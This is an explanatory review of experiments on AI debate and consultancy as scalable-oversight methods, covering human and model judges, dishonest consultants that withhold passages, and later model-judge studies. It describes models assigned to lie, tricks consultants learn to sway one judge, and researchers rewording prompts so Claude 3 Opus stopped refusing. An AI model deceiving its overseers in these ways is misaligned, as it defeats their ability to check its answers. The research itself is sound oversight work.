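When human consultants were dishonest, judges were right 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance. If half of the 96 consultancies had a dishonest consultant, judges must have been right in about 88% of the honest ones to reach 74% overall.

In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, they erred because they failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant. A dishonest debater can also leave out a passage that hurts their case, but the opponent has read the same story and can quote it.

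A persistent judge could sometimes challenge a consultant as an opposing debater would. One published consultancy is about "Muck Man", a story in which people called changelings have their bodies altered to suit other planets. The judge had to decide what the primary benefit of becoming a changeling was. The correct answer was efficient labour and a reduced prison sentence, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

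The consultant began with a fragment of the story about the greater "advantages of changeling bodies". The judge asked what the fragment referred to, then what a changeling was, who became one and why. The consultant answered politely and listed changelings that could glide or jump like grasshoppers. After five speeches, the judge was 75% confident in the wrong answer.

The judge then asked for the text between two of the consultant's earlier quotes. The consultant produced part of it, which described a law that let convicts earn their freedom by serving as changelings. The software labels each certified quote with its position in the story, so the judge could see that some text was still missing and asked for it. The consultant supplied the words on either side of a short gap, which the judge noticed before demanding the complete passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become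 a changeling".

The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 65% to 40% when the consultant supplied the incomplete passage, and to 10% when the judge saw the missing words. The judge offered the consultant a last chance to reply and finished at 90% for the correct answer. The session took nine speeches, and the judge remarked on its length. Michael and colleagues say this outcome was not typical. It also depended on the missing evidence being close to passages the consultant had already quoted. A judge questioning an expert about thousands of documents would have less idea where to look.

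### Why a lying GPT-4 was easier to catch

With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one.

Michael and colleagues think that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges could catch it in a clumsy falsehood or get it to make a good case for the other answer, and either was a strong sign that it was defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant gave no such sign, so judges could never rule out that it was just a better liar. Participants learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, because it might reveal the correct answer while it was supposed to be arguing against it. They also treated missing quotes, or quotes that did not fit the argument, as signs of dishonesty.

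This suspicion could hurt an honest consultant. In one session, the judge had to decide why a murderer in "Out of the Iron Womb!" was trying to kill a man named Bo. GPT-4 argued for the correct answer, that the reader never finds out. The judge asked for evidence against the alternative, that the killer was a rival of Bo's company, and GPT-4 could only reply that there was no mention of such a rivalry in the story. The judge put 99% on the wrong answer, complaining that GPT-4 offered evidence only when asked and had never disproved the alternative. No quote could have disproved it, because the evidence against it was the lack of any mention.

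GPT-4's lies sometimes succeeded. In another session, it argued that a man never left his building because he was locked in, when the correct answer was that he feared radiation. Its own summary of the story described a building cut off from the world by fear of radiation. The judge noticed this and asked about it, but eventually gave the wrong answer an 80% probability.

GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In its debates it quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 out of 5 for how well debaters responded to each other, and gave people 2.5. In the GPT-4 debate about "The Cool War", both sides used the same quote in each of the first five rounds. After seven rounds the judge called the argument circular and ended the debate, giving the correct answer a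 65% probability.

These weaknesses may explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4. A second expert helps only if it exposes what the first one gets wrong, and judges could already catch a single dishonest consultant easily. The results come from one 2023 model that was prompted but not trained to debate. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it a worse liar than its general ability would suggest. Later models may not share this weakness. *Confirmation bias* notes that in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

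### Mistakes in human debates

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a mistake and tagged it with one or more causes. Their percentages are consistent with 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies, so each percentage in the table represents a few sessions.

| Cause | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
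| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Honest side said something false and the judge found out | 8% | 4% |
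| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | | 52% |

The higher percentages for debates can be misleading, because judges made mistakes in a smaller share of debates than of consultancies. Inattention contributed to mistakes in about nine of the 154 debates and five of the 96 consultancies, or between 5% and 6% of each, so debates did not make judges noticeably less attentive. Withheld evidence contributed to mistakes in 13 of the consultancies, or nearly 14%, more than the difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy.

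Early stopping should be the easiest problem to fix. In a debate about "The Avenger", the judge stopped after the opening speeches with 70% confidence in the wrong answer, remarking that there would probably be no follow-up. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped either after one round or as soon as they changed sides, so the debaters could not challenge the reasoning behind the verdict. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations, or rewarding judges more for being correct.

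Honest debaters also caused some of their own defeats. In one debate, which Michael and colleagues selected at random for publication, a factual slip decided the outcome. The debate was about "Jupiter's Joke", a story in which Casey Ritter has to visit the scorpion-like inhabitants of Jupiter and trade emeralds for the secret of their anti-gravity technology. The question was what the title meant. The correct answer was that the supposedly deadly creatures were less dangerous than Casey expected. The wrong answer was that they were tricking him and planned to steal the emeralds and hold him for ransom.

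The honest debater quoted a line describing the creatures as "not ferocious", but also told the judge that the emeralds were already on Jupiter. The judge thought the quote came too early in the story to be reliable, and moved to 65% for the wrong answer. The dishonest debater then quoted a passage showing that the emeralds had been on Mars. The honest debater admitted reading the story too quickly, and pointed out that the location of the emeralds had nothing to do with the joke.

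The dishonest debater had a larger problem, having conceded that the text had no direct evidence of a ransom plan. The judge returned to 50% and asked both sides to connect their arguments to the title. Neither could point to a passage about a joke. The judge finally assigned a 90% probability to the wrong answer, saying that the honest debater had now lied twice.

This judge came close to applying a rule that Michael and colleagues had dropped, under which a debater caught in a lie must lose. The rule makes sense if debaters are so strong that only the one defending the wrong answer would need to say something false, but these debaters were not that strong.

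In another debate, the honest debater lied. The question was whether Perat manipulated Evelyn or trusted her because she had fooled him. The honest debater had a quote showing that Perat accepted Evelyn's false memories. But when the opponent argued that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her father, the honest debater invented a second woman who had fired the gun. The opponent exposed the invention, and the judge put 99% probability on the wrong answer. The honest debater had been free to choose any strategy and did not need the lie to defend the correct answer.

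Better play might raise accuracy, but it is uncertain by how much. One of the study's authors later guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90%. Bowman was less optimistic in his slides, *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), because the project had already involved many months of intensive work and there might be few easy gains left on QuALITY. His caution is reasonable, since participants kept making basic mistakes despite repeated practice and feedback throughout the study.

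### Would more skilled experts widen the gap?

Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as experts become more skilled. They base this partly on a comparison between GPT-4 and people, which supports it if GPT-4 is the weaker arguer. Judge accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with people, while accuracy in consultancy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people.

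The comparison is only weak evidence of a trend, because it covers just two levels of skill and neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition. People and GPT-4 also differed in ways other than skill, including how readily they would deceive. A model trained to be honest might be a poor dishonest consultant even if it could analyse a story as well as any person.

The causes of the mistakes are a better reason to expect the two formats to diverge. In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. A more skilled debater would find more of it. In consultancy, a more skilled liar would be better at hiding the evidence, and nobody else could show it to the judge. Evidence should also be easier to hide in an entire field of research than in a short story.

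Michael and colleagues acknowledge that greater skill would also help dishonest debaters. Their prediction depends on honest debaters gaining at least as much from it, which the error analysis cannot establish because it covers only sessions in which the judge was wrong. It therefore counts the honest side's missed opportunities in debates but not the dishonest side's, which would appear in the 130 debates that the honest side won.

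Some of those victories were easy. Another of the randomly selected debates was about the population of an alien people called the Uxen. In the second round, the dishonest debater gave up, which a system trained to win would not do. The debater made no further argument and asked the judge to "vote for me because it would make me happy". The judge complained about the debater's emojis and ended the debate 99% confident in the correct answer.

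Michael and colleagues warn that a winning strategy for liars may exist that their debaters never found. Reading the transcripts is unlikely to reveal it, because a reader would have to invent a better lie for each debate, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have refuted it. They think finding out whether such strategies exist may require AI debaters that can argue well and are trained hard enough to discover them.

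## Is consultancy the right baseline, and why did the 2022 studies find no benefit?

The 2022 and 2023 results do not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story and quotes from it, and found that adding arguments did not help. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story, and found that judges did better with two opposing experts than with a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The single-expert setup, called consultancy, is a reasonable baseline for testing whether an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest expert, but it cannot show whether arguments add anything to the quotes that come with them.

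| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Quotes only |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Until the judge stops |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | Crowdworkers | Selected freelancers | Mostly experienced debaters |
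| Comparison | Same story and snippets, no arguments | Same story and snippets, no arguments | One expert, wrong half of the time |

Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw the debaters' quotes without the arguments, so they could not overturn the earlier null results. The quotes could account for most of the 84% accuracy in human debates. They may also explain part of debate's advantage over consultancy, since debates revealed less of the story but included quotes in support of both answers. Khan and colleagues found that quotes alone helped more than quotes and arguments together. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a sign that verified quotes provide most of the benefit in debates about these stories.

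The 2023 judges also had months of practice and, unlike the crowdworkers of 2022, no financial reason to hurry. Stricter question selection in 2023 probably also removed many of the interpretive questions that Parrish and colleagues suspected were difficult for debate. Michael and colleagues warn that the accuracy figures from the two designs are not comparable.

### Did longer debates make the difference?

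Michael and colleagues suggest that debate helped their judges, but not judges in earlier studies, because their debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. Nobody has tested these reasons by changing one feature at a time with human judges. Most of the later evidence comes from language models acting as judges, so it is only a rough guide to how people would behave.

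Michael and colleagues think the threat of further rounds in open-ended debates may have discouraged lies and given judges more reason to trust what the debaters said. A debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent exposed the lie, whereas the writers in 2022 faced at most one counter-argument.

Experiments with model judges have found no benefit from extra turns. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on verdicts from earlier story experiments. In the standard format, each debater made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply. The researchers also trained a model for debates that ended after the opening speeches, and the judge was just as accurate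 without the replies. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one-turn and three-turn debates across nine sets of questions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports a similar result for programming problems and for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids. In the paper's version of debate, one model (the proposer) writes a solution and argues for it, and another (the critic) says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance. For the pairs of models where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94% of the time.

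These results count against the idea that more turns help by themselves, but they do not test the idea about incentives. The debates all had a fixed number of turns, so a debater could lie in the last one without the opponent replying. Arnesen and colleagues also could not tell whether their small debater models refuted each other badly or the judge failed to use good refutations. Human judges may benefit more from long debates, since some of the judges' mistakes in 2023 came from stopping too soon.

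### Did questions from the judge help?

Judges' questions probably don't explain debate's advantage over consultancy in 2023, because judges could ask questions in both. Michael and colleagues say that the questions made consultancy a stronger baseline, which would have reduced debate's advantage. Questions could still explain why arguments helped judges in 2023 but not in 2022, if arguments did help in 2023.

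Later tests give little support to this either. Khan and colleagues found no improvement when judges could question the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test. Questions may even hurt in consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared consultancy with a version in which the judge reads one argument and cannot reply. The version without questions did better on their measure of how well each method rewards truthfulness. They suspect that talking to the consultant made their judge easier to manipulate. However, the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and the experiment used only 100 school maths problems. Some of the human judges in 2023, such as the one in the "Muck Man" consultancy, were much harder to manipulate.

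### Does debate only help when the judge lacks the text?

The judge's access to the story is the best-supported of the three explanations. Judges in the 2022 studies could look for the answer themselves, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the arguments told them little they could not learn by skimming. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation by comparing debate with having the judge answer without help.

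Their debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, and their judges were four models of varying strength. In some tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In others, such as maths, logic and science questions, the debaters and the judge saw the same material, and the debaters' only advantage was their ability. The table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered directly, without the article.

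| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges for the tasks where no information is hidden from the judge. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge. On questions that included images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could serve as judge, debate made no significant difference.

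When the judge could read the hidden article, answering directly was more accurate than debate for every judge model. The human judges in the 2022 studies had the article but not enough time to read it properly, so it is unsurprising that arguments helped them less than they helped judges who had no text. But the same results make debate's success with hidden stories less impressive. If debate helps mainly by passing on evidence that the judge lacks, well-chosen snippets might work as well, as they did in 2022.

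Elasky and colleagues show that debate can help even when the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. Debate beat a proposer arguing alone in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's remarks. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

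The 2022 studies may have found no benefit for similar reasons, since judges in the two-turn study already did well without arguments and some judges in the one-turn study ignored them. The comparison has limits, though, because the critics chose whether to agree with a solution, so a judge could do well just by copying a good critic's verdict. When experimenters assign opposite answers to two debaters, a judge can't infer the right answer from the side a debater takes.

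### What single consultancy mixes together

In consultancy with one expert, or single consultancy, nobody replies to the consultant's claims, and if the consultant is dishonest, the judge never hears a case for the correct answer. Debate changes both, so when it does better, the judge may have benefited from the opponent's evidence, the opponent's replies, or both.

Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects with two intermediate formats. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer in a separate session, and the experimenters average the judge's probabilities from the two sessions. Averaging can help even though the judge never compares the arguments. Suppose a trusting judge gives an honest consultant's answer an 80% probability and a dishonest consultant's answer 60%. The judge believes both consultants, so in single consultancy the judge is right only half of the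 time. But the session with the dishonest consultant still gives the correct answer 40%, and the average of 80% and 40% is 60%, so the combined verdict is correct. Averaging cancels out the judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking.

In double consultancy, the judge reads the cases for both answers together and gives one verdict, but neither consultant sees what the other has written. In debate, each side can also reply to the other. The table gives the judge's accuracy on 433 questions from QuALITY's hard subset, averaged over several stages of the models' training. Arnesen and colleagues estimated difficulty by having an early version of their debater choose which answer to defend. A question counted as difficult if the model chose the wrong answer, which it did 34% of the time.

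| Format | Easier questions | Difficult questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine percentage points on both easier and harder questions. On the easier ones, double consultancy closed almost all of the gap, so the judge benefited from hearing both sides but gained almost nothing from the debaters' replies to each other. On the harder ones, double consultancy closed 5.3 of the nine points, leaving debate 3.7 points ahead.

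That remaining advantage may not come from the replies either. A one-turn debate has the same format as double consultancy, because the debaters speak without seeing each other's arguments. The only difference is that Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win against an opponent and the consultants to persuade the judge without one. At first the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training it was more accurate with the debaters, although the difference from the final version of the consultant was not statistically significant.

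The models' use of quotes suggests why. During training, the debaters came to quote about twice as many words from the story. The consultants came to quote less, though the trend was barely significant, and by the end nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's evidence, so debaters learn to provide evidence too. A consultant has no opponent and can learn tricks that work on one particular judge. When the researchers replaced the judge with GPT-4o, the debaters that had persuaded the original judge most often still won most often (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51.

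Training also raised the judge's accuracy by four points in debates, but neither raised nor lowered it in consultancies. Michael and colleagues predicted that judges would do better in debates and worse in consultancies as the experts became more skilled, so this result supports only the first half of their prediction.

Michael and colleagues did not run double consultancy with people, so we don't know how much of their ten-point difference came from debaters replying to each other. A second consultant would probably have prevented some of the mistakes by quoting evidence that a dishonest one withheld. Elasky and colleagues tried adding a second consultant on programming problems and report that it did not eliminate debate's advantage. But their consultants could both support the same solution, so the judge might not have seen a case for each side.

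### When the expert chooses the answer

Another objection to consultancy is that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, which real AI systems do not do. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that when debate beats consultancy, this shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half of the time.

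In open consultancy, a format that Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the expert chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by selecting the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the consultant model's answer when asked directly. They did the same for debate, so that one debater always defended the answer it would have chosen and its opponent defended the other. The model's choice was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

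On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the best judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did better in consultancy. Debate helped only when the expert had chosen the wrong answer. Judges detected these mistakes much more often in debate than in consultancy, but in debate they also doubted the expert more often when it was right.

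Whether this trade is worthwhile for overall accuracy depends on how often the expert is right. Let *r* be the share of questions the expert gets right. Suppose that debate lowers the judge's accuracy by *x* points on those questions and raises it by *y* points on the rest. Debate improves overall accuracy only if

$$(1-r)\,y > r\,x$$

If the expert is right half of the time, as in the 2023 experiment, debate breaks even when it gains one point on the expert's mistakes for every point it loses elsewhere. If the expert is right 88% of the time, debate must gain more than seven points for every point it loses. So an honest expert can make debate appear to have no benefit, even if debate is the better way to catch the expert's mistakes.

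The 192 human participants in *Confirmation bias* showed a similar pattern. They answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from an OpenAI model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but did not improve significantly more from their initial guesses. On the questions the model had got wrong, this group did significantly better than the others, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

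Debate has also beaten an expert that chooses its own answer, so forced lying cannot be the only reason debate beats consultancy. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the lone proposer always defended a solution it had written. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in the three successful pairs of models, mainly because judges endorsed fewer incorrect solutions. The gain for one pair fell to about 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

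Roger proposed a version of open consultancy that is harder to beat, in which the consultant is trained to convince the judge of whichever answer it chose. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor *Confirmation bias* trained consultants this way, so their consultants may have been less persuasive than a system trained on human approval would be.

### The case for forcing experts to lie

Open consultancy has a serious weakness as a baseline, because high accuracy may only show that today's models are usually honest about questions they can answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered more than 90% of their sample of school maths problems, so this method would beat most forms of oversight even though the judge does nothing.

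Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, in which a judge gains nothing by trusting the expert. Forcing the expert to lie in half the sessions also gives experimenters more cases where the expert defends a wrong answer. An expert who is right 88% of the time would do so only about once in eight sessions, and sessions with human judges are expensive.

Forced lying is not the worst case in every respect, though. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less likely to catch a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer than one assigned it at random. They suspect that models choose wrong answers mostly on difficult questions, where the judge is also likely to be fooled. Random assignment makes models defend wrong answers on many easy questions, where lies are easier to spot. The models may also have been poor liars, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

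Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to drop judge accuracy altogether and measure how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

Here *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability the judge gives the system's answer when the system argues for the correct one, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability when it argues for the wrong one. For the trusting judge described earlier, who gives 80% to an honest consultant's answer and 60% to a dishonest one's, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge's accuracy is no better than chance, but the consultant still scores higher by telling the truth, so training on this score would reward honesty. On their maths problems, where the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not, debate had the largest difference of the methods they tried.

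They argue that earlier experimenters were wrong to compare debate and consultancy by accuracy, because the two measures are equivalent only in debates where both sides speak at once. The objection matters when the score depends on the judge's exact probabilities. It disappears if an expert simply wins or loses. Let *W*<sub>H</sub> be the honest consultant's win rate and *W*<sub>D</sub> the dishonest consultant's. With half of the consultants honest, the judge's accuracy is the average of *W*<sub>H</sub> and 1 − *W*<sub>D</sub>, so

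$$W_H - W_D = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

The same equation holds for debate, where accuracy is the honest debater's win rate. For the 2023 results, it gives honesty an advantage of 68 percentage points in human debate and 48 in human consultancy. By this measure, the 50% rule just gives honest and dishonest experts equal weight.

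## Have later studies with human judges found the same?

Later studies have mostly found the same. In three of them, people judged both debates and consultancies in which language models did the arguing. In all three, judges' final accuracy was 9 or 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, close to the 10-point difference that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. The gain over judges' unaided accuracy varied much more, from 7 to 28 points. In a fourth study, people who read a model's arguments for both answers did not do significantly better overall. An attempt to test debates about code failed because the models were too bad at lying.

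### Hidden stories with stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues hid QuALITY stories from the judges, as Michael and colleagues had done, but used language models for all the debaters and consultants. In their main experiment, 21 people made 953 judgments about 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate run with 24 other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

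The 28-point gap between 88% and 60% is approximate because it compares different questions. No judge could answer the same question twice, so the researchers needed new ones for the baseline. The 60% score suggests that one answer sounded more likely than the other on some of the baseline questions.

Each session had three rounds. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300. The researchers hired 30 workers through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not select judges by accuracy, because that would have required an answer key, which a real supervisor would not have.

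GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a copy of the model without access to the story chose the most persuasive one.

In 2023, by contrast, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Accuracy in consultancy was about the same in both studies, so the difference came from the debates. Choosing among 16 drafts cannot fully explain it, because debate still beat consultancy in an early trial where Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without this step. Better prompts may be part of the reason, since Khan and colleagues tuned the debaters' instructions to win more debates, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 often repeated quotes the judge had already seen. The two studies also used different judges and questions.

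The researchers ran each format in two versions. In the static version, judges read a finished transcript, and GPT-4 Turbo had questioned the consultant in their place. In the interactive version, judges asked the questions themselves. Debate beat consultancy in both (p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive). Accuracy in debates was the same in both versions, which surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

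Judges stated their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%, and in debates they tended to be underconfident. Discarding every static debate in which the judge was less than 75% confident would leave 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were correct. But judges of human debates in 2023 were overconfident when they were nearly certain. The scales may account for some of this difference, since judges in the later study could not report 99% confidence.

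Accuracy in debates also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same question and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. They could not tell whether this made up for careless judging or for weak arguments from the honest debater.

The most common causes of mistakes were the same as in 2023. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotes badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Of the 16 judges who completed a survey, 75% said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

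### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Michael and colleagues had predicted that judges would do better in debates and worse in consultancies as the experts became more skilled. Khan and colleagues tested this mainly with model judges. They held a tournament between 20 versions of the debater and rated them with Elo, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win this share of their debates:

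$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

These ratings depend only on which debater the judge preferred, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. As debaters' ratings rose, the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made the same judge less accurate, and both results match the prediction.

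There is less evidence from human judges. GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141, and the researchers also tested two weaker models, Claude 2.1 (79) and GPT-3.5 (−60). By the formula, GPT-4 Turbo should win 59% of its debates against Claude 2.1 and 76% against GPT-3.5. Over 519 judgments on 32 new questions, people were less accurate in debates between the weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants.

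This supports the first half of the prediction, though the questions changed as well as the debaters. People did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though the two models' ratings are 139 points apart. So a model judge's preferences are a rough guide to what persuades people.

### When the judge lacks skill instead of access

In the story experiments, a judge could close the expertise gap by reading for 20 minutes. To test a gap that reading alone could not close, researchers at New York University, including Bowman and Michael, asked people who could not program to judge debates about code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, one of which was a plausible wrong answer generated by GPT-4. The judge could also search the web.

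The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and hired five people who had already judged story debates. GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy problems in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, argued about harder ones in the second.

The dishonest models were not convincing enough. One question was how many sentences in the text "Hello world" begin with the word "I". The consultant defending the answer 1 claimed the text met the condition metaphorically, and the judge took this as a sign of lying. Another consultant said 14 is less than 5. One judge worked out the function step by step without needing either debater. On the harder problems, the honest models also made mistakes, so judges could no longer tell from an error which side was lying.

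Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove every such hint. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps that led to the wrong output, but this improved its lies only slightly.

The researchers abandoned the project in this form but did not count its results as evidence against debate, because judges had done so well in consultancy that an opposing debater would have had little to correct. A useful test of debate needs a lone dishonest expert who can often fool the judge.

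It is easier to create such an expert with a hidden story. A consultant who has read the story can mislead the judge by leaving out a passage, whereas a consultant discussing visible code has to invent an explanation that the judge can check against the code. The choice of wrong answer matters too. Khan and colleagues noticed that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by using tempting answers to questions about ambiguous stories. Code leaves less room for a defensible wrong answer, because a function returns one output for a given input.

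### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject judges already had views on. They recruited 68 people from 650 candidates. Half of those recruited held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued from reference sources for three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The results cover 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

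People with mainstream views can still be wrong about a particular claim. For example, someone who believes masks work might reject the true statement that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Before hearing any arguments, both groups were right a little over 60% of the time.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
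| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Debate's final advantage was statistically significant among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not among sceptical ones (p = 0.2). The difference in this advantage between the groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so it could be due to chance.

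Much of the benefit came from judges keeping correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Across both groups, debate's advantage was largest among judges who were at most 40% confident in their first answer. Their final answers were correct in 76.7% of debates and 56.4% of consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so judges who had questioned a single consultant would have scored better by saying 50% every time. Unlike the judges of the story debates, these judges were overconfident even after debates, especially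 when they stated confidence above 80%.

In the conference version of the study, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and put debate's advantage at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 figure is 10 points, so the climate figure is presumably closer to 4.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

People who use a chatbot usually expect it to be right, unlike judges in a consultancy. The researchers recreated this expectation in the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* by telling participants that the model was correct most of the time. Each person answered four questions, and the model's own answer was wrong on one. Participants were right 55% of the time before getting help. Half of them read arguments for both answers, and everyone could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked before giving a final answer.

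Reading the arguments made people move less far towards the model's own answer. Participants who hadn't read them did significantly worse than if they had copied the model every time (p = 0.003), while those who had read them also did worse, but not significantly.

The arguments made participants' calibration worse, though, whereas judges in the studies by Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, and participants then talked to a single model, so the study tested a weak version of debate at best.

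Participants found the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictory statements, pieced together information from several questions, or both. In 20, GPT-3.5 had simply supported the correct answer when the participant asked about it. People can therefore catch some of a model's errors by questioning it, but these participants missed most of them. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

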